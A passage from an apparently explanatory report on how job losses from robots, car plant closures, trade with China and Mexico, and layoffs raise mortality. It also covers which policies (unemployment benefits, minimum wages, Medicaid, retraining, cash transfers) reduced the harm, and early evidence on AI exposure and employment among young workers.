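Towns lose factory work to robots, but also to plant closures, import competition and layoffs in recessions. If death rates rise by similar amounts whatever the cause, the robot results reflect the loss of work rather than something specific to robots, which would make them more relevant to AI. If deaths also rise among people who had no job to lose, some of the harm must come from the decline of the town as a whole.

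### Car plants that closed

Researchers can only estimate how many robots a town has, but they can look up when its car plant shut. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* uses these closure dates. Its method is therefore independent of the robot research, but three of its four researchers also wrote *Death by Robots?*.

The researchers listed every American car assembly plant operating in 1999 and tracked opioid overdose deaths among adults aged 18 to 65 until 2016. Among counties where manufacturing provided an unusually large share of jobs, they compared 29 where a plant in the local commuting zone closed between 2002 and 2009 with 83 where all the local plants stayed open. Both groups had about one opioid death per 100,000 adults in 2001, and their death rates showed no sign of diverging before the closures.

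After a plant closed, opioid deaths in the county rose for five years and then levelled off. By the fifth year, there were 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 adults than there would have been if the county had followed the same trend as other counties (95% range 2.6 to 14.6). That is about 19 deaths per 100,000 instead of 10, or 85% more.

Robots probably don't explain this rise in deaths. The plants that stayed open presumably kept buying robots, so deaths rose more in the places that had fewer of them.

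The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among white men aged 35 to 65 and 6.4 among white women aged 18 to 34. The study doesn't record who had worked at the plants, but some of the youngest men must still have been at school when the plant closed, so their deaths can't be explained by losing a job there, though they might be explained by losing the prospect of one.

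Drug supply is again the main rival explanation. The comparison accounts for nationwide changes in supply but not regional ones, and only ten commuting zones lost a plant. If heroin spread faster in a few of them, the result would look much the same. Deaths from heroin and other illicit opioids did rise clearly, by 5.8 per 100,000, while the estimate for prescription opioids (4.4) was too imprecise to rule out no change. But a regional surge in heroin should also have raised deaths in less industrial counties, where the effect of closures was much smaller and not statistically significant. Migration out of the affected counties did not detectably change.

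### Imports from China and Mexico

In October 2000, Congress made permanent the low tariffs on Chinese goods that it had previously reviewed every year. The tariffs barely changed, but the threat of a steep increase disappeared, and American firms moved more of their purchasing to China. Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, measured each industry's exposure to this change as the gap between the low tariff and the high tariff that could have replaced it. They combined these gaps with each county's mix of jobs in 1990 to get a shift-share measure of local exposure.

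This measure has an advantage over the one for robots because most of its variation between industries comes from tariff rates that Congress set in 1930, which can't have been a response to an industry's troubles in the 1990s.

Moving a county from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added 2 to 3 drug overdose deaths per 100,000 people in each year after the change, compared with an average rate of 5 in 2000. Pierce and Schott found the increase only among white people, and across most age groups from 20 to 54. Before the change, death rates had not been rising faster in the more exposed counties. Unemployment in those counties rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the share of people in the labour force fell by a similar amount.

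The estimate changed little when Pierce and Schott accounted for state laws on opioid prescribing. When they allowed each state to follow its own path from year to year, which would absorb most differences in drug policy and some in supply, overdose deaths still appeared to rise, but the estimate became very imprecise. They don't claim to know how lost work led to overdoses. In the American Economic Association's article *Numbing the China shock* (2020), Schott suggested that people might have obtained painkillers while claiming disability benefits, or turned to drug dealing for income.

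Pierce and Schott found no detectable change in suicides, alcohol-related liver disease or any of sixteen broad categories of disease. However, an earlier version of the paper (Pierce and Schott 2016) reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks. The overdose result is well supported, but the findings for other causes of death seem to depend on the details of the analysis.

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, found a much broader rise in deaths after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) began to remove tariffs on Mexican goods in 1994. They compared commuting zones that had similar shares of manufacturing jobs but made different products, so some faced more Mexican competition than others. This helps to separate NAFTA's effect from that of the long decline in American manufacturing, which also complicates the robot studies.

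Over the next fifteen years, average exposure to NAFTA raised the age-adjusted yearly death rate by 0.68% (95% range about 0.3% to 1.05%). The increase was gradual and closely matched job losses, about 80% of which were in factories. It was largest among men who were 25 to 44 in 1994. Their death rate rose by 8.9% in the most exposed quarter of zones relative to the least exposed, compared with 1.9% for the whole population.

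Drug deaths and suicides increased, but so did deaths from almost all of the eleven leading causes. This makes O'Brien and colleagues' finding of more cardiovascular deaths in areas with more robots easier to believe. The NAFTA result also held when Finkelstein and colleagues controlled for the opioid epidemic.

About half of the additional deaths were among people who were 65 or older in 1994. Three-quarters of those were women, mostly widows, and few of them could have lost a factory job. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that children and grandchildren who lost work could no longer help these women financially. In survey data from the same years, widows over 65 received about twice as much money from younger relatives as married women of the same age. The evidence is only suggestive, but the loss of family support is a plausible way for job losses to cause deaths among people who had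 stopped working long before.

NAFTA had no detectable effect on the share of people with health insurance, so loss of insurance is unlikely to explain much of the rise in deaths. Smoking increased, and more people described their health as fair or poor.

This broad rise is hard to reconcile with Pierce and Schott's finding that only overdoses increased. Finkelstein and colleagues also studied Chinese imports, and estimate that mortality from all causes rose by 1.54% for each percentage point of employment lost. From a baseline of about 880 deaths per 100,000 people a year, that is 13 or 14 additional deaths per 100,000, several times the increase in overdose deaths that Pierce and Schott found. The estimate for Chinese imports is very imprecise, though, and the true figure could be close to zero.

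The deaths also weaken the case for NAFTA. Earlier research had estimated that the agreement permanently raised American real wages by 0.11%. When Finkelstein and colleagues put a money value on the lost years of life, the gain became a net loss for a 45-year-old man, worth 0.17% to 0.45% of his consumption. Like the national robot calculations, their estimate assumes that cheaper goods did not improve health in the rest of the country.

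### Workers who lost their jobs

Area-level studies can't isolate the effect of losing a job, so researchers also follow individual workers. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania's payroll records to Social Security death records for 1980 to 2006. They studied men who worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 while his firm was shrinking by at least 30% from its peak. About 7,300 of the 21,600 men in the main sample were displaced.

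In the year after displacement, these men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who had not lost their jobs that way. The difference narrowed over time, but was still 10% to 15% twenty years later. If it lasted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

The later deaths matter more than these percentages suggest, because older men have higher death rates. The death rates in the table are not adjusted for differences between the two groups.

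| Period | Deaths per 1,000 displaced men a year | Deaths per 1,000 other men a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1994–1999 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 2000–2006 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 1.6 |

About as many additional deaths occurred two decades after the layoffs as in the first period, so a study that stopped after five years would have missed most of them.

Employers might have chosen to lay off their least healthy workers, which would make job loss look more dangerous than it is. Sullivan and von Wachter tested this by comparing everyone at a shrinking firm, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. An employer's choice of whom to lay off can't affect this comparison. After they adjusted for only about 30% of the workers having lost their jobs, the long-run effect was of a similar size. They also excluded men who died in the year of the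 layoffs, since payroll records don't show whether a man lost his job or died while he still had it.

Displacement raised later mortality even among men who found other work. The increase was 7% to 9% among those who had some earnings in Pennsylvania in every year from 1980 to 1986. Most of these men had settled into steady work, but they earned 15% to 20% less than they would have without the displacement. Based on the relationship between earnings and mortality among all the men, this loss of pay could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run increase in deaths.

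Groups of workers who could expect to lose more pay, such as those from high-wage industries, also had larger increases in mortality. Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim that lower pay caused the deaths. A layoff that leads to depression, for example, could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life.

These deaths also show that job loss can be lethal even when prescription opioids are not widely available. Mortality rose most steeply in the early and mid-1980s, a decade before OxyContin came on the market in 1996. Opioids may have made job loss more dangerous later on.

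The men in this study were long-serving employees, many of them steelworkers, who lost their jobs in a severe regional slump. Sullivan and von Wachter acknowledge that their results may overstate the effect of a typical displacement. The men resemble the workers whom robots displaced more than they do office staff. The sample contains no women because too few had held such stable jobs.

Finkelstein and colleagues converted their NAFTA estimate into an effect per displaced worker and obtained a 15% rise in mortality, which is within the range that Sullivan and von Wachter found. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the conversion attributes every additional death to a displaced worker. About half of those deaths were among older people, and Sullivan and von Wachter found that displacement after age 60 had almost no long-run effect. Job loss probably accounts for much of the rise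 among people of working age, while most of the additional deaths among older people must have come about indirectly.

### Job loss in northern Europe

Job loss also raises men's mortality in Sweden, which has universal health cover. This suggests that losing health insurance is not the main reason American workers die after layoffs. Eliason and Storrie (2009), in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?*, identified everyone in Sweden who lost a job because their workplace closed in 1987 or 1988, and found that men's risk of dying rose by 44% over the first four years. That increase is only slightly below the bottom of the Pennsylvanian range for the first year.

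*Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Browning and Heinesen, 2012) used records of the entire Danish population from 1980 to 2006. It found that job loss increased overall mortality among men with steady work histories, including deaths from circulatory disease and suicide. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2018) found that losing a job because a firm closed raised older men's probability of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or six deaths per 1,000 men. It also found evidence that stress and lifestyle changes were responsible.

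A whole workplace closing is a particularly good test because the employer doesn't choose whom to dismiss. Everyone loses their job, healthy or not.

Women have received less attention in this research. One exception is *Alcohol related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015), which followed displaced Swedes for twelve years and found more alcohol-related hospital stays and deaths among both sexes. The increase among women was mostly in alcohol dependence, while men also had more poisonings and liver disease.

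Some studies find no harm. Browning, Dano and Heinesen (2006), in *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes*, found that displacement in Denmark did not increase hospital stays for stress-related disease, and argued that their data would have revealed even a small effect. Two of them later found more deaths among displaced workers in Denmark, including from circulatory disease, so the results must differ because of the methods or the outcomes studied. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Finnish study that found no excess deaths and a Norwegian one that found somewhat more deaths.

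Public health care and generous benefits therefore don't reliably prevent deaths soon after a layoff. They may do more to prevent later deaths, because displaced workers in Europe typically lose less pay than Americans do, and lost pay seems to affect long-run mortality. The European studies generally follow workers too briefly to tell.

So if German workers exposed to robots did avoid such deaths, the most likely reason is that most of them kept their jobs, not that they had health insurance.

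### Why death rates fall in recessions

Recessions lower mortality, contrary to what the findings above would suggest. Christopher Ruhm showed in 2000 that death rates in American states fall when the economy weakens, and later studies found the same in Canada and several European countries. Finkelstein and colleagues put recessions and trade shocks on the same scale by calculating how much mortality changes when an area's employment rate falls by one percentage point. The 95% ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

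| Cause of the fall in employment | Share of lost jobs in manufacturing | Change in death rate per point of employment lost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly fluctuations | 33% | −0.35% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% | −1.3% to −0.2% |
| NAFTA | over 80% | +1.44% | +0.3% to +2.5% |
| Chinese imports | over 90% | +1.54% | +0.1% to +3.0% |

The recession results describe everyone who lives in an area, and even in a bad recession most people don't lose their jobs. Mortality falls by a similar percentage at all ages, so the great majority of the deaths avoided are among the elderly. Few of them work, so recessions must lower their mortality mainly by changing their surroundings, possibly by making the air cleaner. Finkelstein and colleagues looked for an effect of NAFTA on pollution and found none, but the monitoring data covered only 40% of the population.

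For people of working age, Ruhm's findings may reflect healthier habits and fewer accidents at work or while commuting. But suicides rose with unemployment in Ruhm's data, according to Pierce and Schott. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a study of American counties in which a 1% increase in the unemployment rate (presumably one percentage point) was associated with 4.6% more overdose deaths. Total mortality can still fall in a recession because overdoses and suicides are a small share of all deaths.

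Recessions can therefore reduce deaths in the population while increasing deaths among people who lose their jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter make this argument about their own results, reasoning that a recession barely changes the average worker's lifetime income and gives him a little more free time. A long-serving employee who loses his job loses much of his future earnings and, once he finds new work, has no more free time than before.

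The same reasoning could explain why a town's permanent decline has a different effect from a temporary slump. People who expect a closed plant to reopen can borrow, wait and keep their plans. If the closure is permanent, they have to accept worse work or move, their children face poorer prospects, and relatives who depended on their pay lose it permanently.

### Factory jobs or lasting losses

Finkelstein and colleagues propose a simpler rule, that the effect of job losses on mortality depends on the type of job lost. In the Great Recession, each percentage point of employment lost in manufacturing raised mortality by 1.4%, while each point lost elsewhere lowered it by 1.1%. Using only the recession data, they predicted that mortality would rise by 1.1% from NAFTA and 1.4% from Chinese imports, close to the actual estimates of 1.44% and 1.54%.

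Lost factory jobs raised mortality whether prime-age men or other people had held them, and lost jobs in other sectors lowered it in both cases. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that factories employ many men of prime working age, whose health might suffer most from losing work. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that manufacturing jobs were unusually good, with higher pay, stronger unions and longer tenure, so the people who lost them lost more. This fits the Pennsylvanian finding that mortality rose most where job loss cost workers the most pay.

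Robots fit the general pattern of the trade shocks but not the rule about factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers employment by 0.39 percentage points. If these job losses had the same effect as those caused by imports, mortality would rise by about 0.6% across all ages. O'Brien and colleagues estimate a larger rise of about 1.5% for men aged 45 to 54, but NAFTA's effect was also several times larger among working-age men than in the whole population. The deaths attributed to robots are therefore roughly what one would expect from a lasting loss of jobs, even if robots do no other harm.

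However, only about a third of the jobs that robots eliminated were in factories. By Finkelstein and colleagues' recession estimates, job losses raise mortality only if more than about 44% of them are in factories, so robots should have lowered the death rate slightly.

Either the robot mortality estimates are wrong or the rule doesn't extend to robots, and the second is at least as likely. A shop that closes in a recession may reopen when customers return, but one that closes because the plant has permanently cut its workforce probably won't. Factory jobs lost in the Great Recession may also have been less likely to come back than other jobs. If so, the apparent effect of manufacturing partly reflects the permanence of the job losses. Finkelstein and colleagues do not separate the effect of manufacturing from that of permanent job loss.

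The difference matters for AI, which threatens many jobs outside manufacturing. Recessions probably reduce deaths because economic activity falls, which means less traffic, less pollution and fewer accidents. If AI takes over office work while output keeps growing, there is little reason to expect those benefits, even though the rule about factories, taken literally, implies that losing jobs outside manufacturing would reduce deaths. And if the danger comes from permanently losing a well-paid job, many office workers have as much to lose as steelworkers did. None of these studies covers a lasting loss of well-paid office work.

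## Which policies reduced the harm

If lasting job losses raise mortality, governments might prevent some of the deaths by replacing lost income, paying for health care or helping people find new work. American states differ in how much of this help they provide, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether robots raised mortality less in the more generous states. Other researchers have studied the policies one at a time, usually without looking at robots.

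### Differences between states

Among middle-aged men, robots did raise mortality less where public support was more generous. O'Brien's slides set out the differences by cause of death:

- Where Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was less generous, robots had a larger effect on both overdose deaths and suicides.
- Where unemployment benefits were less generous, robots had a larger effect on suicides.
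- Where the minimum wage was lower, they also had a larger effect on suicides.
- In "right-to-work" states, which ban contracts that require workers to pay union fees, they had a larger effect on overdose deaths.

The slides give the direction of each difference but not its size. The finding is about how much deaths from certain causes rose with each additional robot, but summaries of the research often describe this imprecisely. Penn LDI writes as though right-to-work and low-wage states simply had the most overdoses and suicides, and Brookings extends the result to deaths in general.

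These are moderating effects, meaning differences in how strongly a shock acts under different policies. Suppose one more robot per 1,000 workers led to ten more deaths per 100,000 men in states with low benefits and six in states with high benefits. Raising benefits in the low-benefit states would not necessarily prevent four of those ten deaths, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways. Using European robot numbers helps isolate the effect of robots, but nothing comparable isolates the effect of a state's policies.

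Gun laws are one possible explanation for the suicide results. *U.S. state policy contexts and mortality of working-age adults* compared eight areas of state policy with death rates from 1999 to 2019 and found an especially strong association between gun safety laws and men's suicides. If states with low unemployment benefits also have weak gun laws, more of the men who lose work there will have a gun at home. Education and community ties could matter too. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, the team's 2020 working paper, found that robots led to fewer overdose deaths in counties with more college graduates and more social capital (roughly, trust and civic life).

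The policies also tend to go together. Between 1993 and 2007, most southern states had right-to-work laws and no state on the Great Lakes did, so comparing states with and without these laws partly means comparing southern and northern factory towns. Many southern states also had low benefits and no minimum wage above the federal one. The four findings may therefore be largely the same finding.

The Medicaid result is also puzzling because most states in those years did not offer Medicaid to adults without dependent children, however poor, unless they were disabled. Many of the men who lost factory work could not have enrolled even in a fairly generous state. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College suggests that generous states spent some of the money on drug treatment, which could have helped the men who did qualify. But the result may simply reflect other ways in which those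 states looked after people.

Comparing states with one another can be misleading. *The Health Effects of US Unemployment Insurance Policy* followed 16,108 Americans who were aged 50 to 65 when they joined. People in states with 1% higher unemployment benefits had 18% lower odds of heart disease, far too large a difference for the benefits to have caused. When the researchers compared each state with itself over time, the relationship disappeared.

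One result from O'Brien and colleagues also changed direction between versions. The abstract of the 2020 working paper reports that automation raised mortality more in states with lower rates of opioid prescribing. In O'Brien's later slides, automation raised overdose deaths more in areas with more prescription opioids per person, and the Yale Daily News (2022) reported the published finding the same way. Both could be true, since the first compares states and covers mortality in general, while the second covers only overdose deaths. Or the abstract might contain an error.

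The later version is the better one to rely on because it matches the journal article. But until someone explains why the versions differ, this comparison only weakly supports the idea that job loss kills more people where opioids are plentiful.

### Unemployment benefits

Studies that compare each state with itself over time give better evidence. Unemployment benefits suit this method because each state caps the weekly payment and changes the cap often. In 2010 the cap was $200 in Alabama and $721 in Massachusetts.

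*The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality* (Hill, Regmi and Swensen, 2026) tested whether higher caps on weekly unemployment benefits prevented deaths after mass layoffs. A layoff counted as a mass layoff if at least 50 people from one workplace claimed benefits within five weeks. The study tracked American counties quarterly from 1995 to 2010 and controlled for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. In the quarter after a mass layoff, suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose by 0.23 per 100,000, or 6%. Each additional $100 in the weekly cap reduced that rise by 0.06, or about 27%.

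Both effects appeared only in that quarter. They were clearest among men, white people and those aged 45 to 54, close to the group in which O'Brien and colleagues found the most deaths from robots. The benefits reduced suicides but not overdose deaths, as in the comparison between states. This agreement makes it more likely that unemployment benefits prevented some of the suicides that robots would otherwise have caused.

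The size of the effect is harder to interpret. In their cost calculation, Hill and colleagues treat the rise of 0.23 as what would happen in a county with no unemployment benefits. At the average cap of $356, their estimates imply a rise of only about 0.02 (0.23 − 0.06 × 3.56). Taken literally, this means existing benefits prevented about nine-tenths of the suicides that mass layoffs would otherwise have caused. No state had a cap near zero, so this conclusion depends on assuming that each $100 added to the cap, starting from zero, prevents the same number of suicides.

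If existing benefits already prevent most of these deaths, the case for raising the cap further is also weaker. Hill and colleagues calculate that an extra $100 a week would cost about $6 million a year in the average county and prevent about one suicide, which government agencies would value at about $7 million. But if most of these deaths are already prevented, only about 0.3 suicides a year would be left to prevent. On the other hand, the $6 million estimate is too high, because many claimants earn too little to reach the cap and would not receive the extra money. The calculation also leaves out every other benefit of the payments, so it is a poor guide to whether they are worth the money.

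*Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?* (Cylus, Glymour and Avendano, 2014) used yearly data from 1968 to 2008. At average benefit levels, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.18 more suicides per 100,000 people aged 20 to 64. Raising a state's maximum benefits by 10% reduced that increase by about 0.05.

This estimate of 0.05 is probably too large. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, the same increase in benefits reduced suicides by about 0.02 among men and 0.01 among women, and neither result was statistically significant. The overall effect should lie between these two, so the estimate must partly reflect something else. Cylus and colleagues call the effects small and conclude that raising benefits would probably be an inefficient way to prevent suicides.

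Researchers disagree about whether unemployment benefits reduce overdose deaths. According to Hill and colleagues, *Unemployment Insurance and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Wu and Evangelist, 2022) found initial evidence that benefits reduce opioid deaths after layoffs. Hill and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data, but it disappeared once they controlled for changes within each state and year. Wu and Evangelist could not apply that control because their benefit measure varied only by state and year.

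Wu and Evangelist looked at layoffs over two years, which may work better than a single quarter because opioid deaths kept rising for five years after car plants closed. A study covering only the first few months would miss most of those deaths.

Researchers disagree about whether economic support during the pandemic reduced overdose deaths. In Syracuse University's *Study: Pandemic Policies Linked to Overdose Spike* (2024), Douglas Wolf says that support such as expanded unemployment benefits appears to have reduced them in 2020. Mulligan (2022), in *Lethal Unemployment Bonuses?*, argues that generous payments increased drug deaths by making work less attractive and giving people more money and time for drugs. Drug deaths dipped in the months between the $600 weekly bonuses and the later $300 ones, especially in the age groups that claimed most. Isolation, treatment and the drug supply were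 also changing in those months, so neither account is conclusive.

Unemployment benefits also affect health in less extreme ways. Kuka (2018), in *Quantifying the Benefits of Social Insurance*, found that when states replaced an additional ten percentage points of lost pay, the share of job losers with health insurance rose by 2.1 points, from an average of 64%. Unemployed people were also 3.4 points more likely to have had a check-up in the past year. They rated their own health slightly better, but only when unemployment was high.

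Kuka found no change in conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, which may develop too slowly for this kind of study to detect. People binge drank on about one more day every six months.

In *Dying to Work*, Packham and Ahammer found that women in Austria who could claim benefits for nine more weeks filled fewer prescriptions for opioids and antidepressants and were less likely to apply for disability benefits. Hill and colleagues note that the study detected no effect on deaths.

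### Minimum wages and tax credits

Raising the minimum wage or the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners, also seems to prevent suicides. *Can Economic Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?* (Dow, Godøy and colleagues) compared states before and after they made either change. Among adults with little education, a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced non-drug suicides by 2.7%, and a 10% rise in the tax credit reduced them by 3.0%. Neither policy detectably changed deaths from drugs or alcohol.

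This again matches the comparison between states, where low minimum wages affected suicides but not overdoses. The likely gains are modest. Dow and colleagues estimate that raising both policies by 10% would prevent more than 700 of the country's more than 40,000 suicides a year.

These figures describe all adults with little education, most of whom had not lost a job. Someone with no earnings gains nothing from either policy, and the tax credit is small for people without children. Both could still help the many displaced workers who take much worse jobs.

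### Health insurance and deaths

Medicaid has the strongest evidence of preventing deaths. From 2014, the Affordable Care Act paid for states to cover nearly all low-income adults, but some states joined late or refused. *Saved by Medicaid*, a 2025 working paper by Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer, uses these differences to study 37 million low-income adults. Expansions raised Medicaid enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality in the whole group by 2.5%. If all of that fall came from people who gained cover, their risk of dying fell by about 21% (2.5 ÷ 12).

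Wyse and Meyer published their analysis plan before they began, so they could not choose the method that gave the best result. The deaths avoided included those of younger adults, who accounted for nearly half of the years of life saved because they had longer left to live.

A policy can save lives without weakening the link between robots and deaths. If Medicaid lowered every town's death rate by 2.5%, the gap between car-making towns and other places would hardly change. Wyse and Meyer did not study displaced workers separately, and Swedish men had higher mortality after workplace closures despite universal health coverage. Medicaid probably helps displaced workers for the same reasons it helps other poor people. That help still matters to people who lost their insurance along with their jobs.

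### Retraining, wage insurance and job-search programmes

Other policies are meant to restore displaced workers' earnings. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition, paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits. Government investigators, some more lenient than others, decided which groups of workers qualified. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, a 2018 study of about 300,000 workers, Benjamin Hyman used these differences in leniency to compare similar people who did and did not get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of that period.

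The same programme offered wage insurance to some workers aged 50 and over, paying part of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they no longer claimed covered the cost of the scheme.

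Neither study measured health. Restoring pay could plausibly prevent some deaths, since lower pay may explain much of the long-run harm to displaced men in Pennsylvania. But the gains from retraining had faded after ten years, and the Pennsylvania men were still dying at higher rates after twenty. The programme also covered only jobs lost to trade, so workers who lost jobs to robots did not qualify.

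European studies do measure deaths, but they compare whole countries. A 2009 study by David Stuckler and colleagues covered 26 European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. According to the review *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession*, it found that a 1% rise in unemployment (presumably one percentage point) raised suicides among people under 65 by 0.79%. Each additional $10 per person that a country spent on job-search help, training and similar programmes reduced this effect by 0.038 percentage points. At that rate, spending about $200 per person would remove the link between unemployment and suicide, but given the statistical uncertainty, the true figure could be anywhere from about $110 to nearly $2,000.

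*The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* summarises a later study of 24 European countries that found a weaker effect. For men, the same arithmetic gives about $360 per person. Unemployment also had a smaller effect in countries where more people trusted others. Those countries may also spend more on helping people find work, so it is hard to tell whether trust or spending protects people.

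*The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors* reports that a systematic search up to October 2018 found only six studies on unemployment policy and suicide. Two of the six examined job-search and training programmes, but they used overlapping groups of European countries, so they are not independent tests.

Stuckler and colleagues found no protective effect from spending on unemployment benefits. Cylus and colleagues point out that such spending rises automatically when unemployment rises, which makes it a poor measure of how generous the benefits are. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against the American findings.

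### Cash payments

A guaranteed income would reach people whether or not they had worked. In the largest American trial, 1,000 adults on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that stress and access to food improved a good deal at first, but the improvements did not last. Mental health was no better after the first year. Physical health did not improve, and the results were precise enough to rule out even very small gains.

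The trial's results may not apply well to displaced workers. Its participants were aged 21 to 40 and received extra income, whereas displaced workers lose income they relied on. The trial was also far too small to detect changes in deaths. But the timing of its effects fits the American research on unemployment benefits. In both, money brought early relief that soon faded.

Evidence from Brazil looks much more favourable. *Relationship between the Bolsa Família national cash transfer programme and suicide incidence* compared people who received the country's main cash payment with similar people who did not. At ages 25 to 59, there were 6.8 suicides per 100,000 among recipients and 13.4 among the others. Many recipients were extremely poor, so a small payment may have changed their lives more than $1,000 a month changed the Americans' lives. But the study did not assign the payments at random,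 and such a large difference suggests that the two groups also differed in other ways.

| Policy | Study | People studied | Health result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Hill and colleagues | Americans aged 25–54 in counties with mass layoffs | Fewer suicides | One quarter |
| Unemployment benefits | Kuka | Unemployed Americans | More insurance and check-ups | Up to two years for insurance |
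| Minimum wage, tax credit | Dow and colleagues | Americans with little education | Fewer suicides, no change in drug deaths | Unclear |
| Medicaid | Wyse and Meyer | Low-income Americans | Fewer deaths from all causes | Several years |
| Retraining | Hyman | Americans who lost jobs to trade | Not measured | Earnings gain faded within ten years |
| Wage insurance | Hyman, Kovak and Leive | The same, around age 50 | Not measured | Higher total earnings in the long run |
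| Job-search help and training | Stuckler and colleagues | 26 European countries | Weaker link between unemployment and suicide | Unclear |
| Guaranteed income | Miller and colleagues | Low-income Americans aged 21–40 | Less stress, no change in physical health | About a year |

### Medicaid after a layoff

The American budget law of July 2025 makes Medicaid harder to get for people who have just lost a job. Adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion must work, study, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours a month, or have a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. States must apply the rule from January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time.

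The law exempts some groups, including parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious health problems. Being laid off does not exempt a person, and looking for work on one's own does not count toward the requirement. New applicants must have met the requirement in the month before they apply, and a state can extend this to three months. Someone who loses a job at the end of March could qualify by applying in April, when March's hours still count. If they live on savings while looking for work and wait until May to apply, they could be turned away. A person who fails the requirement also loses access to subsidies for private insurance.

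States can ask to suspend the rule in counties with high unemployment, defined as 8% or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. Robots would rarely have triggered this exception, because most of the additional people without jobs left the labour force and so did not count as unemployed. One more robot per 1,000 workers would have raised the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so the rise would have been about one point even in the most exposed areas, which gained up to ten robots per 1,000 workers.

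## Health and jobs where AI is already in use

Robots and import competition seem to have raised mortality mainly by putting people out of work permanently. So far there is little sign that AI has done this to many people. American employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. Health researchers have mostly studied people who use AI at work or worry about it, and hardly any who have lost a job to it.

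### Measures of AI exposure

Researchers estimate an occupation's exposure to AI in several ways, none of which records whether anyone has lost work.

Some measures rate what AI could do, so an occupation can score highly on them even if nobody in it uses AI. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) took the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, a US government database, and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rate how susceptible each task is to language models. An index by Tolan and colleagues (2021) links 59 work tasks to 14 mental abilities, and those abilities to 328 benchmarks that track progress in AI. Database and network specialists score highest on this index and street vendors lowest.

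Other measures are based on actual use of AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, to tasks in O*NET. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it.

The people in these conversation logs are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from business customers. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of conversations. A score built from the logs therefore reflects who uses Claude as well as what AI can do.

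To test how much the source of the logs matters, Yin and Ogut repeatedly estimated the relationship between exposure and employment in American data from 2015 to 2024, changing only that source. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.12 percentage points less employment using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points less using the latest. Using data from Claude's business customers, more exposure was associated with more employment.

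Their correction divides each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of jobs. For computing, that means dividing consumer scores by about 9.4 (32 ÷ 3.4). The correction shrank the employment estimate by 93% for Claude, leaving no detectable effect, and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, where an effect remained. It adjusts only for the mix of occupations, so the corrected score is still wrong if the programmers who use Claude bring it tasks that aren't typical of their occupation. The logs are also a poor way to find displaced workers, because a translator who has lost her clients no longer has translation work to bring to a chatbot.

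### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, mainly using the capability ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

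Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

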